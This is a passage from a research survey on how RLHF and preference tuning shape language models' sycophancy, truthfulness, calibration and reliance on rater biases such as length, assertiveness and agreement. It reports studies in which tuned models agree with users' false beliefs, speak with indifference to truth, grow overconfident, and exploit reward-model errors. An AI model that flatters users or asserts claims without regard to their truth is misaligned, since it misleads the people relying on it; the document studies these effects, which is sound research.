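If agreeing answers already have the lower average weight, the penalty is zero. In the worked example, it is 0.49 points, equal to the lead that raters gave to agreement, so the tuned model would go back to agreeing 30% of the time. The penalty only stops RLHF from adding to the sycophancy the model started with.

The argument for this penalty is that it changes as little else as possible. Shapira and colleagues prove that the model it produces is closer, in KL divergence, to the result of ordinary RLHF than any other tuned model that agrees with false beliefs no more often than the starting model does. It should therefore keep most of RLHF's other improvements. Calculating a separate penalty for each prompt would be impractical at scale, so they also derive a version with a single λ for all prompts that contain a false belief.

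They did not train a model with either version. They cite Papadatos and Freedman, who reduced sycophancy by subtracting a measure of agreement from the reward in best-of-N selection. That result supports using a penalty, but not the claim that this one preserves the most of RLHF's other benefits.

Such a penalty needs an automatic way to recognise agreement, which is difficult when an answer conveys agreement through emphasis instead of stating it. Any detector will make mistakes, and optimisation may exploit them just as it exploits mistakes in the reward model. The developer also has to know which of users' beliefs are false, which is easy for a test set with an answer key but hard for questions the raters themselves get wrong.

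### Indifference to truth

A model can look right without agreeing with anybody. *Machine Bullshit*, by Liang and colleagues (2025), uses the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's definition of bullshit as speech without regard for whether it is true. This differs from lying, because a liar keeps track of the truth in order to hide it. The paper counts empty rhetoric, vague qualifications and unverified claims as bullshit, along with true statements chosen to mislead.

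Liang and colleagues measure this indifference with a "Bullshit Index", which compares what a model asserts with its internal belief, estimated from the probabilities it assigns. The index is close to 0 when assertions closely follow beliefs and close to 1 when the two are unrelated. A consistent liar would also score low, since its assertions would still depend on its beliefs.

"Machine Bullshit" found that RLHF significantly increased bullshit. If the model's probabilities are a fair measure of its beliefs, this is compatible with the superficial alignment hypothesis, because the model may keep its knowledge while its statements come to depend less on it. For a user who sees only the statements, the effect is much the same as if the model had lost the knowledge.

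### Trusting users and trusting documents

If post-training mainly taught deference to users, tuned models should give more weight than base models to what users tell them. In *How Large Language Models Balance Internal Knowledge with User and Document Assertions*, Li, Chu and colleagues (2026) found that tuned models gave users less weight relative to documents than base models did. They tested 27 models on multiple-choice questions about common sense and school mathematics. Before the question, the prompt could include a statement about the answer from a user, a document or both. Each statement could be right or wrong, and they kept the wording similar for both sources.

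Li and colleagues estimated how much a correct statement from a user or a document multiplied the odds of a correct answer, then divided the figure for users by the figure for documents. A ratio above 1 means users had more influence. In the Llama family, the average ratio fell from 1.19 for base models to 0.85 after post-training. In the Qwen3 family, it fell from 0.95 to 0.84. They suggest that post-training may favour authoritative sources, though their comparison doesn't show which stage of post-training was responsible.

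A falling ratio doesn't always mean that users lost influence. On the common-sense questions, post-training raised the user's figure for Llama-3-8B from 10.0 to 12.5, but it raised the document's figure more, from 7.8 to 11.4. Both figures fell for the larger Llama-3-70B. The mathematics questions provide the clearest evidence that post-training doesn't make models more deferential in general. A correct hint from a user multiplied the base Llama-3-8B's odds of answering correctly by about 60, but multiplied the post-trained version's odds by only about 12.

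These figures are based on correct statements, whereas sycophancy concerns false ones. In a separate test, Li and colleagues measured how often models kept a correct answer when a user or document contradicted it. On average, they kept it only 31% to 41% of the time, depending on the source and the set of questions. When the model was wrong and the user or document was right, models adopted the correction 78% to 90% of the time. Most models accepted claims in the prompt without distinguishing well between true and false ones.

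The models in this test could reply only with a letter, so the results don't cover praise, tone or persuasive argument. The results suggest that some apparent sycophancy is a more general tendency to accept claims in the prompt, which base models also have. Further supervised fine-tuning could reduce this tendency. When Li and colleagues fine-tuned models on examples that combined correct and incorrect statements from both sources, the models became significantly better at telling which statements to accept.

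## Whether tuning changes what a model knows, can reach or will say

Supporters of the superficial alignment hypothesis say that a model's knowledge comes from pretraining, and their critics say that later training adds to it. Much of this dispute turns on the word "knowledge". Lake Constance has an area of about 536 square kilometres, and a language model could know this in three senses:

- **Stored.** The model's weights (its parameters) contain the figure, so some procedure could recover it from them, even if nobody has found that procedure.
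- **Reachable.** The model produces the figure with some effort from the person using it, such as a well-chosen prompt, many attempts or a little extra training.
- **Said.** The model gives the figure when somebody simply asks.

Unless it guessed luckily, a model that says the figure can reach it, and so must have stored it. But a model can store the figure without being able to reach it, or reach it without saying it, so training can change what a model says without changing what it has stored. The hypothesis is mainly a claim about what pretraining stores. Critics such as Raghavendra and colleagues measured how many questions a model answered correctly, which is closer to what it will say, so both sides could be right about the same model.

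### Knowledge as the length of a program

Vergara-Browne and colleagues replace the disputed word with a quantity. They define a task as a collection of inputs, with a probability for each, and a rule for scoring outputs. The *task complexity* at a target score δ is the length of the shortest program that reaches that score:

C(T_δ) = min { length(P) : score(P) ≥ δ }

T is the task, P is a program, and score(P) is its average score over the inputs. For school mathematics at 90% accuracy, the shortest program is presumably very long, because it has to understand English, plan the steps and do the sums. A second quantity gives the program free use of a trained model's weights, θ:

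C(T_δ | θ) = min { length(P) : score(P with θ) ≥ δ }

The amount of information a pretrained model contains about a task is the length of the program needed without the model minus the length needed with it. The hypothesis says that for many tasks of practical interest, the program must be long without the model but can be short with it.

No method can compute the shortest program, so the researchers wrote many programs and recorded the length and score of each. The length includes the script and any data it contains, but not standard software libraries or the work of finding the program. Some programs contain a compressed prompt, some contain compressed training examples and fine-tune the model on them before it answers, and others contain a small set of extra weights. These three kinds correspond to the three usual arguments for the hypothesis, so the framework puts all three arguments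 on one scale.

Three open base models, SmolLM3 with 3 billion parameters and Olmo 3 with 7 and 32 billion, solved between 2.6% and 29.6% of the GSM8K school maths problems without help. A program of 4,358 bits, or 545 bytes, raised the largest model's score to 72.2%. A program of that size holds about as much data as a short paragraph of plain text, far too little to teach a model arithmetic. A program of 151 kilobytes raised the same model's score to 78.4%, and much longer programs hardly improved on this. The result was similar for translation from English to French, where a program of 3,992 bits raised the 7-billion-parameter model's score from 22.6 to 34.4 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with reference translations.

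Getting the best possible score from a base model could take a much longer program. On the school problems, the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 needed about 600 kilobytes to reach its maximum, and SmolLM3 kept improving until the program was 6.2 gigabytes long. For the post-trained versions of both models, lengthening the program beyond about 1.25 kilobytes had very little effect.

### What the measure grants each side

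Supporters of the hypothesis can point to the effect of pretraining. The best program got the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 to 67.6% on the school problems with pretrained weights, but no program got it above 1.1% with random weights. On this account, post-training mostly makes it easier to reach a score that the pretrained model could already reach.

One objection is that post-training also raised the best score that any program reached. For SmolLM3, the maximum rose from 58.4% to 82.8% on mathematics and from 49.6% to 70.5% on IFEval, a test of following instructions. The base model may still have had the ability, because an untried program might score higher. The post-training data of both models also included the training examples for these two tests, which the researchers acknowledge could partly explain why the post-trained versions needed so little further help.

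A 6.2-gigabyte program could hold an entire replacement model, because SmolLM3's 3 billion parameters take about 6 gigabytes to store at 16 bits each. A score achieved with a program that long is not evidence about what the original model contained.

Vergara-Browne and colleagues use their definition to answer two of the critics. They accept the finding of Raghavendra and colleagues that accuracy keeps rising with more examples, and reply that reaching a higher target takes more information. Chen and colleagues counted as superficial only what a model could learn by adjusting its final layer. Vergara-Browne and colleagues see no reason for that limit, and show that adjusting the final layer is an inefficient way to adapt Olmo 3, since the resulting programs are long and not very accurate. The reply is fair, but it makes the hypothesis easier to satisfy. A change deep inside the model that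 gave it a new way of working through a problem would now count as superficial, provided somebody could describe it briefly.

The measure also suits broad skills better than individual facts. A hundred sentences, each describing a news event from after the end of pretraining, fit into a few kilobytes. A program containing them might raise a base model's score on questions about those events, although the model never knew about them. The definition deals with this in principle, because a program that worked without the model would need the same sentences, so subtracting one program's length from the other's gives the model no credit for them. In practice, the researchers cannot estimate the length of the program that works without the model, and they say that this prevents them from measuring the information directly.

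The 545 bytes that bring out a base model's mathematical ability don't help a person who doesn't have them, so post-training can improve what the model says even when it adds nothing to what the weights store.

### One test, two directions

Researchers can look for a change in knowledge by comparing a model's scores before and after tuning, but the results depend on what the training rewarded. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) gives results for TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions. The base model scored only slightly better than GPT-3.5, but after RLHF it scored much better. The tuned model was less likely to choose a common saying over the truth.

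Preference training can make a model's answers more accurate without teaching it new facts. Pretraining text contains both popular misconceptions and corrections of them. A base model predicts what people write, so it may repeat a misconception that appears often. Training that favours the correction changes which of the two learned claims the model outputs.

The same kind of training can also lower the score. For *More RLHF, More Trust?*, Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju (2024) trained four small models with 1.4 to 7 billion parameters on about 100,000 comparisons from Anthropic's public data on helpfulness and harmlessness. They first used SFT on the replies people had chosen, then applied either reinforcement learning or DPO. Accuracy on a multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA fell by 25% on average, mostly because of SFT. Anthropic had not expected its crowdworkers to do much fact-checking,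 so they chose the replies they liked better, and imitating those replies would teach a model little about resisting misconceptions. The models are small and old, but the result shows that RLHF has no fixed effect on truthfulness.

Two other tests in the same paper show how a score can change without any change in what a model knows. In one, the models' rate of agreement with statements expressing stereotypes rose from below 40% to above 80% after training. The researchers suggest that training on helpfulness makes models more inclined to agree with users. The other test asked whether certain actions were against human morality. The models wrongly said no 57% of the time before training and about 40% afterwards, which the researchers count as an improvement in ethics. However, every action in that test was wrong, so "yes" was always the correct answer. A greater tendency to say yes would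 produce both changes, even if the models had learned nothing about stereotypes or morality.

Lambert quotes Qwen's developers as saying in 2023 that DPO raised people's ratings but lowered benchmark scores. A lower score might mean that the model lost a fact, became less willing to state it, or stated it in a form the test didn't accept.

### A base model that recalls more

The most direct claim that tuning reduces a model's factual knowledge comes from a competition entry described in *The Instruction Tax on Factual Recall* (Khalil and Mourad, 2026). A model with up to 32 billion parameters had to list all the correct answers to queries such as which countries border a given country, who has won an award, or how large a lake is. Entrants could not fine-tune the model or let it search for information. Khalil and Mourad scored 0.6836 out of 1 with the base version of Google's Gemma 3 27B,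 and 0.5681 with the best system they built around the instruction-tuned version.

The difference of about 0.12 could have come from the prompts or the way answers were selected instead of the weights. The researchers gave the base model a few complete sentences of the form "The total area of X is Y square kilometres", followed by an unfinished one about the place in the query. They collected between 64 and 256 completions for each query and kept the answers that recurred often enough. The tuned model answered questions through its chat interface, with various hints about how to approach them. It then checked its own candidate answers one at a time, and a statistical model selected the final list.

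Khalil and Mourad tested this by running the completion system on both versions of four models, refitting its thresholds for the different models. The table also gives results from a smaller pilot test, in which they asked for the areas of 100 places, using several wordings and 8 to 12 attempts. The table's last two columns show how often at least one attempt gave the correct area.

| | Base model's lead with the same system | Correct area appeared: base | Correct area appeared: tuned |
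|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.085 | 95% | 69% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.085 | 84% | 47% |
| Mistral-Nemo | 0.016 | 90% | 87% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 0.000 | 82% | 77% |

For Gemma 3 27B, about three-quarters of the original gap remained when only the weights differed, and prompting and selection account for the rest. For Gemma 2 27B, a model of the same size from the previous generation, no gap remained. The loss, whatever its cause, therefore depends on how a developer tunes a particular model and isn't inevitable when a base model is turned into an assistant.

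Using the same system for both versions could favor the base model, because the researchers designed the system for a base model, and base models are good at continuing a list of facts. But the tuned Gemma 3 27B scored about 0.60 with this system and 0.57 with the one built for chat, so the unfamiliar format doesn't seem to have handicapped it much.

A tuned model could also lose points without losing any facts if it answered when it should have abstained. About a fifth of the queries have no correct answer, such as the place of death of someone who is still alive, and a system gets full credit for leaving them blank. But in the original comparison the gap was largest for areas (0.20) and seating capacities (0.16), which always have an answer. It was only 0.01 for countries' land borders, which are much more widely known.

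Khalil and Mourad conclude that the tuned Gemma 3 model forgot facts it had learned, but their experiment shows only that some tuned models are worse at producing certain facts with moderate effort. If a model gives the correct area in 5% of its attempts, ten attempts will all miss it about 60% of the time. Tuning also tends to make a model's answers less varied, as Kirk and colleagues found for summaries, so an answer that was rare in the base model could disappear from a small sample and still be in the weights. Because the experiment compares only base models with finished ones, it also doesn't show that preference tuning caused the loss.

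### What the model represents and what it answers

Sampling can't easily show whether a model has lost a fact or rarely expresses it, but looking at the model's internal activity can help. Laubrock trained classifiers on that activity and found that post-training improved answers about negated statements but worsened answers about whether a person or an AI had written a German text. He also traced when each change happened in three of his six model families, because their developers had published the model after supervised fine-tuning (SFT).

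The table covers negated claims about geography, such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China", and plain claims about various facts. Each figure is the chance that a model leans more towards "true" for a randomly chosen true statement than for a randomly chosen false one. Guessing gives 50%, and a lower figure means the model tends to lean more towards "true" for false statements than for true ones. Laubrock reports the equivalent values of d′, a measure of how well a judge can tell two things apart.

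| | Base model | After SFT | Final model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negated statements, OLMo 2 7B | 71% | 99% | 99% |
| Negated statements, Apertus 1.5 8B | 27% | 100% | 100% |
| Negated statements, OLMo 3 7B Think | 100% | over 99% | over 99% |
| Various facts, OLMo 2 7B | 90% | 89% | 90% |
| Various facts, Apertus 1.5 8B | 84% | 88% | 88% |
| Various facts, OLMo 3 7B Think | 87% | 83% | 83% |

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) caused almost all of the change in the answers, whether they improved or got worse. The later stages, including preference tuning, barely changed either judgement. This is some of the most direct evidence that preference tuning leaves factual judgements largely unchanged, although it comes from three fairly small models and two sets of simple statements.

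The classifiers help to explain why answers improved so much more on negated statements than on plain ones. They scored perfectly on negated statements, so a base model that answered badly could improve a lot without learning anything. On plain statements, they reached only 91% to 94% in the three base models above, not far ahead of the models' own answers, so there was little unused information for tuning to bring out. OLMo 3 is the exception that seems to have lost information, because the classifier's score fell from 91% to 88% and the model's answers also got worse.

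Laubrock's results also suggest that the base models were ignoring the "not" in negated statements. He trained a classifier on plain statements about cities and countries and applied it to the negated ones. In the base versions of OLMo 2 and Apertus, it labelled them the wrong way round, as if the labels depended only on whether the city and country matched. A statement that Bokaro is not in China, for example, would be labelled false. After SFT, the same method gave mostly correct labels. He did not test whether the base models' answers followed this pattern statement by statement.

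On authorship, the final model did worse than its base model in 14 of 18 comparisons across the six families. The decline again came mostly from SFT. For textbook summaries, the equivalent figure for Apertus fell from 62% to 49% after SFT and stayed there, while OLMo 2's fell from 47% to 36% and ended at 38%. However, one version of OLMo 3 got worse at judging chat messages only at the preference stage. The decline is an average, and individual models' answers changed considerably with the wording of the question. Only 8 of the 18 comparisons showed a decline with all three wordings that Laubrock tried.

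Most of the models did better when they were shown 16 correctly labelled texts before each question, but in all five comparisons the tuned model still did worse than its base model. The information was therefore harder to reach after tuning, as well as less likely to appear in the answer.

A successful classifier shows that a model contains this information, but not that the model uses it, so calling it "knowledge" needs some care. Classifiers that used only word frequencies identified the AI texts at least as well as those trained on the models' internal activity. The clues were in the words themselves, so a model that had merely read the text would contain them without being able to recognise AI writing in any useful sense.

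Laubrock therefore also transferred internal activity from one version of a model to another while it processed a question. For authorship, transferring the activity at the words of the text had no effect by the middle of the network, but transferring it at the words after the text, where the question appears, carried over the whole difference between the base and SFT versions. This fits the view that tuning changes how a model uses what it has read. The result was different for negated statements in OLMo 2, where transferring the SFT version's activity at the words of the statement gave the base model up to 82% of the improvement. The effect was almost as large when the statement came before the question, so SFT had changed more than format or style: it had changed how this model represented a negated statement even before the model had a task to perform.

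The training data may explain why one judgement improved and the other declined. The SFT data for OLMo 2 contained 2,685 requests to judge statements as true or false, and Laubrock found none that asked whether a person or an AI had written a text. The evidence is only a correlation, and the keyword search could have missed some examples.

### Confidence after tuning

A model can also contain information about how likely it is to be wrong. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) summarises the usual finding that base models are reasonably well calibrated on multiple-choice questions, and that instruction tuning and RLHF worsen their calibration even when accuracy improves. The standard source is OpenAI's work on GPT-4.

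The formula for ideal RLHF shows how accuracy and calibration can move in opposite directions. For example, a base model might be given a set of questions with two possible answers each. It gives the more likely answer a probability of 70%, and that answer is correct 70% of the time, so the model is perfectly calibrated. If it samples answers from these probabilities, it will be right 58% of the time (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3).

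Now suppose that the reward model scores the likelier answer one point higher on every question. With an optimisation strength of β = 3, that answer's probability rises to about 98%. The model now almost always gives the likelier answer, which raises its accuracy to 69%. But its computed confidence is 98%, so it is badly overconfident. It has learned nothing new about the questions. Its probabilities no longer match how often its answers are right, because they now partly reflect what earns a reward.

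In this idealised case, someone who knew the rewards could reverse the calculation and recover the original 70%. A researcher with both versions of the model could still recover the uncertainty, but a user sees only the confident answer.

Other measurements are consistent with tuned models giving more extreme probabilities. Laubrock told models that either 20% or 80% of the texts in his study came from an AI, and measured how this changed their preference for answering "AI". An ideal judge's log odds should shift by ln 16, or 2.77, between the two percentages. The base models shifted by 6% to 51% of that amount. Five of the six post-trained models shifted by more than that amount, up to almost four times as much. They also reacted more strongly to differences between the texts, so part of their larger shift comes from a general tendency towards extreme answers rather than special attention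 to the stated percentage.

*Mapping from Meaning* (2025) found that answers from the RLHF chat version of Llama 2 depended more on how a question was worded than the base version's did. A model that responded only to meaning would give the same distribution of answers whatever the wording. The base model was already well calibrated on individual wordings, and combining several wordings did little to improve its calibration. The paper suggests that pretraining produced a model that generalises well across wordings and that post-training may have made it overfit.

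Preference tuning isn't responsible for all of this. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* cites a finding that instruction-tuned models are more confident in an answer when it appears as their own earlier output than when the user supplies it. It also cites the argument that most benchmarks give no points for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a guess with a 10% chance of being right scores higher on average than admitting ignorance. Developers who select models by such scores will favour those that guess, regardless of what raters prefer.

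### When truth decides the label

In preference tuning, a developer can check which of two answers is true instead of asking people which they prefer. The Bradley-Terry model fits any set of choices between two answers, so the training method stays the same, but it then rewards accuracy directly.

Checking raters' labels against reliable sources helps most on questions where the raters are wrong more often than right. Suppose a model starts out giving the true answer half the time, and its raters choose the true answer in 60% of comparisons. If the raters are equally accurate on every question, ideal RLHF with β = 3 raises the model's accuracy from 50% to 77%. But if they are right 90% of the time on half of the questions and, because of a shared misconception, only 30% of the time on the other half, accuracy rises only to about 54%, even though the raters' average is still 60%. The model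 then gives the true answer almost always on the first half and only 7% of the time on the second. A fact-checker's occasional mistakes do little damage if they are spread evenly across questions.

This calculation assumes that the reward model can learn the right preference for each question. But it has to generalise from the questions it was trained on, and correct labels don't guarantee that it will do so well. Laubrock's experiment with 2,000 correctly labelled news texts illustrates this risk, although it used SFT instead of preference tuning. OLMo 2 became almost perfect at telling AI writing from human writing in new texts of the same kind, whereas training on random labels left it close to guessing. On chat messages, the model trained on correct labels fell to the equivalent of 34%, because some features that marked AI writing in the news texts marked human writing in the chats.

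### How researchers could settle it

An experiment on this question would have to measure all three senses of knowledge on the same facts, using versions of one model from before SFT, after SFT and after preference tuning. Researchers could ask every question once, in ordinary words, to find out what each version says. They would need several kinds of prompt, and many more attempts than Khalil and Mourad used in their pilot test, to find out what each version can reach. An answer with a 5% chance of appearing on each attempt needs about 59 attempts to have a 95% chance of appearing at least once. Each version should also receive the same prompts, including those designed for the others.

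Testing whether the tuned model still stores a fact requires another step. The researchers could take the facts that the base model gave and the tuned model did not, and briefly fine-tune the tuned model on half of them. If it then gave facts from the other half, those facts must have been in the weights all along, since they were not in the new training data. The researchers could use facts from after the end of pretraining as a control, because the model might get some answers right just by becoming more willing to guess.

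If the missing facts could be recovered but the control facts could not, tuning would have affected what the model could reach or was inclined to say, as the superficial alignment hypothesis predicts. If the missing facts could not be recovered, that would suggest the model had lost them, though a different method might still recover them. Running the test before and after preference tuning would also show whether that stage contributed to the change, or whether the change had already happened when the model learned to imitate example answers.

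## What raters reward besides accuracy

Preference tuning makes a model give more of the kinds of answers raters chose, so its effect on correctness depends on how much correctness influenced their choices. Correctness seems to strongly influence raters' choices on ordinary questions. *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024) describes a public dataset for training reward models, for which about 1,000 American raters scored answers from 0 to 4 on five qualities. The table shows how strongly helpfulness scores correlated with the other four scores in this dataset and its predecessor, HelpSteer. A correlation of 1 means a perfect linear relationship, and 0 means none.

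| Correlation with helpfulness | HelpSteer | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 0.85 | 0.94 |
| Coherence | 0.63 | 0.50 |
| Complexity | 0.24 | 0.18 |
| Verbosity | 0.26 | 0.06 |

The researchers suggest that correctness matters more in the newer dataset because nearly all of its answers are coherent, so raters distinguish them by factual accuracy.

Wang and colleagues collected their ratings under favourable conditions. They removed prompts that contained code because their raters lacked the expertise to judge them. At least three people scored each answer, and the researchers and their contractor eventually excluded about half of the annotations, including those of people who consistently disagreed with other raters. The "correctness" scores are the raters' own opinions, which nobody compared with an answer key.

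Since the same person gave both scores, a good overall impression could have raised both. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, found signs of this in a different group of raters. As an attention check, they included some answers that a model had written for a different prompt. An off-topic answer can still be true, and the instructions asked raters to judge factual errors regardless of the prompt, but raters reported more factual errors in the off-topic answers. Part of the 0.94 may come from people assuming that an answer they like is accurate.

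### How a high correlation can mislead

Even with a genuine correlation of 0.94, raters can make systematic mistakes on hard questions. Raters who are nearly always right can still share a few misconceptions, and preference tuning would push the model towards the wrong answer on the questions these affect.

RLHF creates another difficulty because the reward model compares answers that a single model gives to the same question, and those may be almost equally correct. By contrast, the answers in HelpSteer2 varied widely in correctness because they came from people and from models with between 8 and 340 billion parameters.

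In HelpSteer2, correctness accounts for 89% of the variance in helpfulness (the square of their 0.943 correlation). Correctness has a standard deviation of 1.27 points across the dataset, while everything else that affected the helpfulness scores, including chance, has a standard deviation of about 0.42 points. If a model's answers to one question had a standard deviation of only 0.2 points in correctness, and everything else varied as before, correctness would account for only about a sixth of the variance in helpfulness. Some of the remainder would be random disagreement, which training couldn't consistently exploit, but it could exploit any part that came from length or tone.

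### Length

In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) tested how much of the improvement from RLHF comes from longer answers. They trained Llama-7B models, which are old and small by current standards, on three sets of preferences. WebGPT contains human judgements of long answers to general questions. In the Stack Exchange set, preferences are inferred from upvotes on technical answers. RLCD consists of conversations in which a model generated both the better and the worse replies.

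To separate length from other improvements, the researchers grouped answers by length in 20-token ranges and measured how much the reward rose within each group. They also trained a second version of each model without a reward model, rewarding it only for approaching a target length. Language models that imitate human raters then compared both versions with the SFT model.

| | WebGPT | Stack Exchange | RLCD |
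|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs in which the longer answer was preferred | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |
| Average length before and after RLHF, in tokens | 100, 230 | 203, 257 | 59, 94 |
| Share of the reward gain not due to length | 2% | 53% | 27% |
| Wins against SFT after ordinary RLHF | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| Wins against SFT with the length reward | 56% | 59% | 64% |

The 2% for WebGPT is a rough estimate, because few answers from before and after training were of similar length. A stronger penalty on drifting from the starting model kept the lengths closer, and the figure was then 15%. The simulated raters may also have been biased toward long answers themselves.

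The WebGPT raters had only a mild preference for length, since always choosing the longer answer would match their choices 55.7% of the time. The reward model seems to have exaggerated this preference, because its scores for answers to the same question had a correlation of 0.72 with length. It predicted only 61.5% of the raters' choices correctly, so it had learned little about what else they wanted. Singhal and colleagues found that it was most confident about pairs where the raters had preferred the longer answer, and that its most confident mistakes were mostly on pairs where they had preferred the shorter one.

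The researchers reduced this effect by adding training pairs in which an answer to the right question was ranked above a good answer to a different question, so that the reward model had to rely on content. The resulting WebGPT assistant wrote 139 tokens on average instead of 230. Simulated raters chose its answers over the ordinary RLHF model's 49% of the time, so the extra length had apparently added almost nothing they valued.

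Length can also be useful, as Singhal and colleagues acknowledge, and their results contain some evidence of this. The longest of eight answers from the WebGPT SFT model averaged 141 tokens but won only 48% of comparisons with an ordinary SFT answer. The model trained on the length reward won 56% with shorter answers, averaging 118 tokens, so the simulated raters can't have been responding only to the number of words. The researchers suggest that the penalty on drift kept the model from padding its answers with repetition, so it had to become more descriptive.

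### Assertiveness

A confident tone makes factual errors harder to notice. Hosking and colleagues instructed several models to summarise news articles, describe products and explain how to do things, either "authoritatively, assertively and persuasively" or in a cautious and uncertain way. Crowdworkers who had not seen the instructions looked for errors, and the researchers carefully checked 300 examples for each type of error themselves.

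The crowdworkers missed factual errors that the researchers caught, more of them in assertive answers and fewer in cautious ones. The cautious answers contained fewer factual errors than answers written with no instruction about tone, apparently because they were shorter and made fewer claims, but the crowdworkers thought they contained more. The comparison leaves out refusals, which the cautious instruction made much more common. The researchers acknowledge that their own judgements were not strictly unbiased.

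Ratings of assertiveness correlated at 0.68 with ratings of overall quality from a separate group. Good answers may also sound more assured, so this doesn't show that raters rewarded assertiveness itself. In an earlier experiment, Hosking and colleagues estimated how much different errors lowered the overall score. Refusing to answer lowered it most. Factual errors and misrepresentations of the supplied text lowered it much less, and they take more knowledge or effort to notice than a refusal does.

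Some stylistic preferences are compatible with accuracy. Complex language had a correlation of 0.53 with perceived quality, and the researchers found fewer factual errors in the more complex answers. Raters would therefore have had some reason to take complexity as a sign of accuracy.

### Expressed doubt

*Relying on the Unreliable* (Zhou, Hwang and colleagues, 2024) examines both a public reward model and its training data, so the raters' bias can be compared with the reward model's. When the reward model scored differently phrased answers to questions about capital cities, plain statements, such as "It's Nouakchott", averaged 4.03. Confident phrasing, such as "I'm 100% certain", averaged 0.82, and hedged phrasing, such as "I'm not sure, maybe", averaged −1.86.

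They then looked at four datasets used to train the reward model, one of them synthetic. Confident phrases appeared in 2.72% of the preferred texts and 2.95% of the rejected ones, so the labels did not favor them. Hedges appeared in 4.47% of preferred texts and 5.02% of rejected ones. In direct comparisons, hedged texts won about 9% less often than plain ones.

The reward model penalized hedging much more than the raters did. It scored plain statements 5.9 points higher than hedged ones, which under the Bradley-Terry formula would mean that raters choose the plain version in more than 99% of comparisons. The two measurements aren't fully comparable, because a hedge is a much larger part of a one-line reply than of a long answer. But the difference is large enough to suggest that the reward model considerably amplified the raters' slight bias, as it did with length.

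Zhou and colleagues found that GPT-3 and its SFT version used hedges more often than confident phrases. The version trained with RLHF used confident phrases more often, as would be expected if the reward favored them.

If people hear plain statements as confident, these results are consistent with the finding that assertive answers got higher ratings. Zhou and colleagues showed 25 participants only the opening words of an answer and asked whether they would rely on it or look it up. The participants chose to rely on plain statements nearly 90% of the time, about as often as on openings that explicitly claimed certainty.

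### Agreement with the user

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, looked for a preference for agreement in 15,000 pairs of answers from Anthropic's helpfulness data. GPT-4 compared the two answers in each pair on 23 traits, such as which was more truthful, more empathetic or closer to the user's beliefs. The researchers then estimated how much each trait influenced the raters:

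P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + … + α₂₃φ₂₃)

Each φ is 1 if answer A has more of the trait, −1 if B has more and 0 if neither does. Each α is the weight of that trait, with the other traits held constant. The formula correctly predicted 71.3% of choices it had not been fitted to, about as many as a 52-billion-parameter preference model trained on the same data.

No trait had an effect of more than about 6 percentage points on an answer's chance of being preferred. Matching the user's beliefs, biases and preferences was consistently among the most influential traits, though not always first. Truthfulness, as judged by GPT-4, also made an answer more likely to be preferred.

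Agreeing with someone who is right is good behaviour, so a general preference for agreement isn't necessarily a preference for sycophancy. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues separated the two in *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) by also classifying the user's claim as valid, invalid or contested. They used a language model as the grader, and it matched the majority human judgement about 92% of the time in a validation test. The table shows how often the preferred answer was the more agreeable one, minus how often it was the less agreeable one, in percentage points.

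| | Anthropic's data | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid factual claims | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Contested moral or interpersonal claims | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Invalid moral or interpersonal claims | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

In all three datasets, the two answers were most often equally agreeable. Raters modestly preferred agreement overall, and much of that preference concerned claims that deserved agreement. The last row is the most worrying for Arena, whose visitors strongly favoured answers that endorsed a mistaken view of a moral or personal matter. The Community Alignment raters, who came from five countries and took part in a project about diverse values, slightly favoured the less agreeable answer.

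Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the preference for agreement depends on who rates the answers and what they are asked to do. Other differences may contribute, such as the fact that the two answers in an Arena comparison usually come from different models, so the more agreeable one may have been better in other ways. The researchers also point out that when the data is full of valid claims, raters can reward agreement for good reasons and a model can still learn to associate agreement with reward in general.

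Sharma and colleagues tested raters on 266 misconceptions, sorted into eight levels of difficulty by the probability Claude 2 assigned to each being true. For each one, they produced a persuasive answer that agreed with the misconception, a bare correction, and a correction with an explanation. To make the agreeing answer persuasive, they generated 4,096 versions and kept the one a preference model scored highest.

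The preference model used to train Claude 2 scored the agreeing answer above the bare correction 95% of the time. It usually scored the explained correction above the agreeing answer, but on the hardest misconceptions it scored the agreeing answer higher 45% of the time. The correction did much better with an explanation, which suggests that much of the 95% came from a preference for fuller answers.

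Crowdworkers without internet access compared answers that agreed with a misconception with answers that corrected it and explained why. They tended to prefer the corrections, but less reliably when the misconceptions were harder. They hadn't expressed the misconceptions themselves, so they had no personal reason to want agreement.

Optimisation made these errors matter more. The researchers told a model to be sycophantic, then used the Claude 2 preference model to pick the best of 4,096 answers to each of the hardest misconceptions. About 75% of the selected answers were sycophantic. With a judge that always preferred truthful answers, the figure would have been about 25%, so for many of the misconceptions the model had produced a truthful answer, but the preference model scored a sycophantic one higher.

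### Thoroughness, polish and citations

A thorough, well-written answer can win over experts too. *Is Stack Overflow Obsolete?* (Kabir, Udo-Imeh and colleagues, 2023) compared answers from the free version of ChatGPT to 517 programming questions with those people had posted on Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers. In its analysis, 52% of ChatGPT's answers contained incorrect information and 77% were more verbose than the human answers.

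Twelve programmers then compared answers from the two sources. They preferred ChatGPT's 35% of the time and overlooked the misinformation in its answers 39% of the time. When asked why they had preferred some incorrect answers, they mentioned how comprehensive and articulate those answers were. Overall, though, they preferred the human answers and rated them as more correct. The model is long out of date, so its error rate is weak evidence about current assistants, but the programmers' reasons for preferring wrong answers could apply to any model that writes well.

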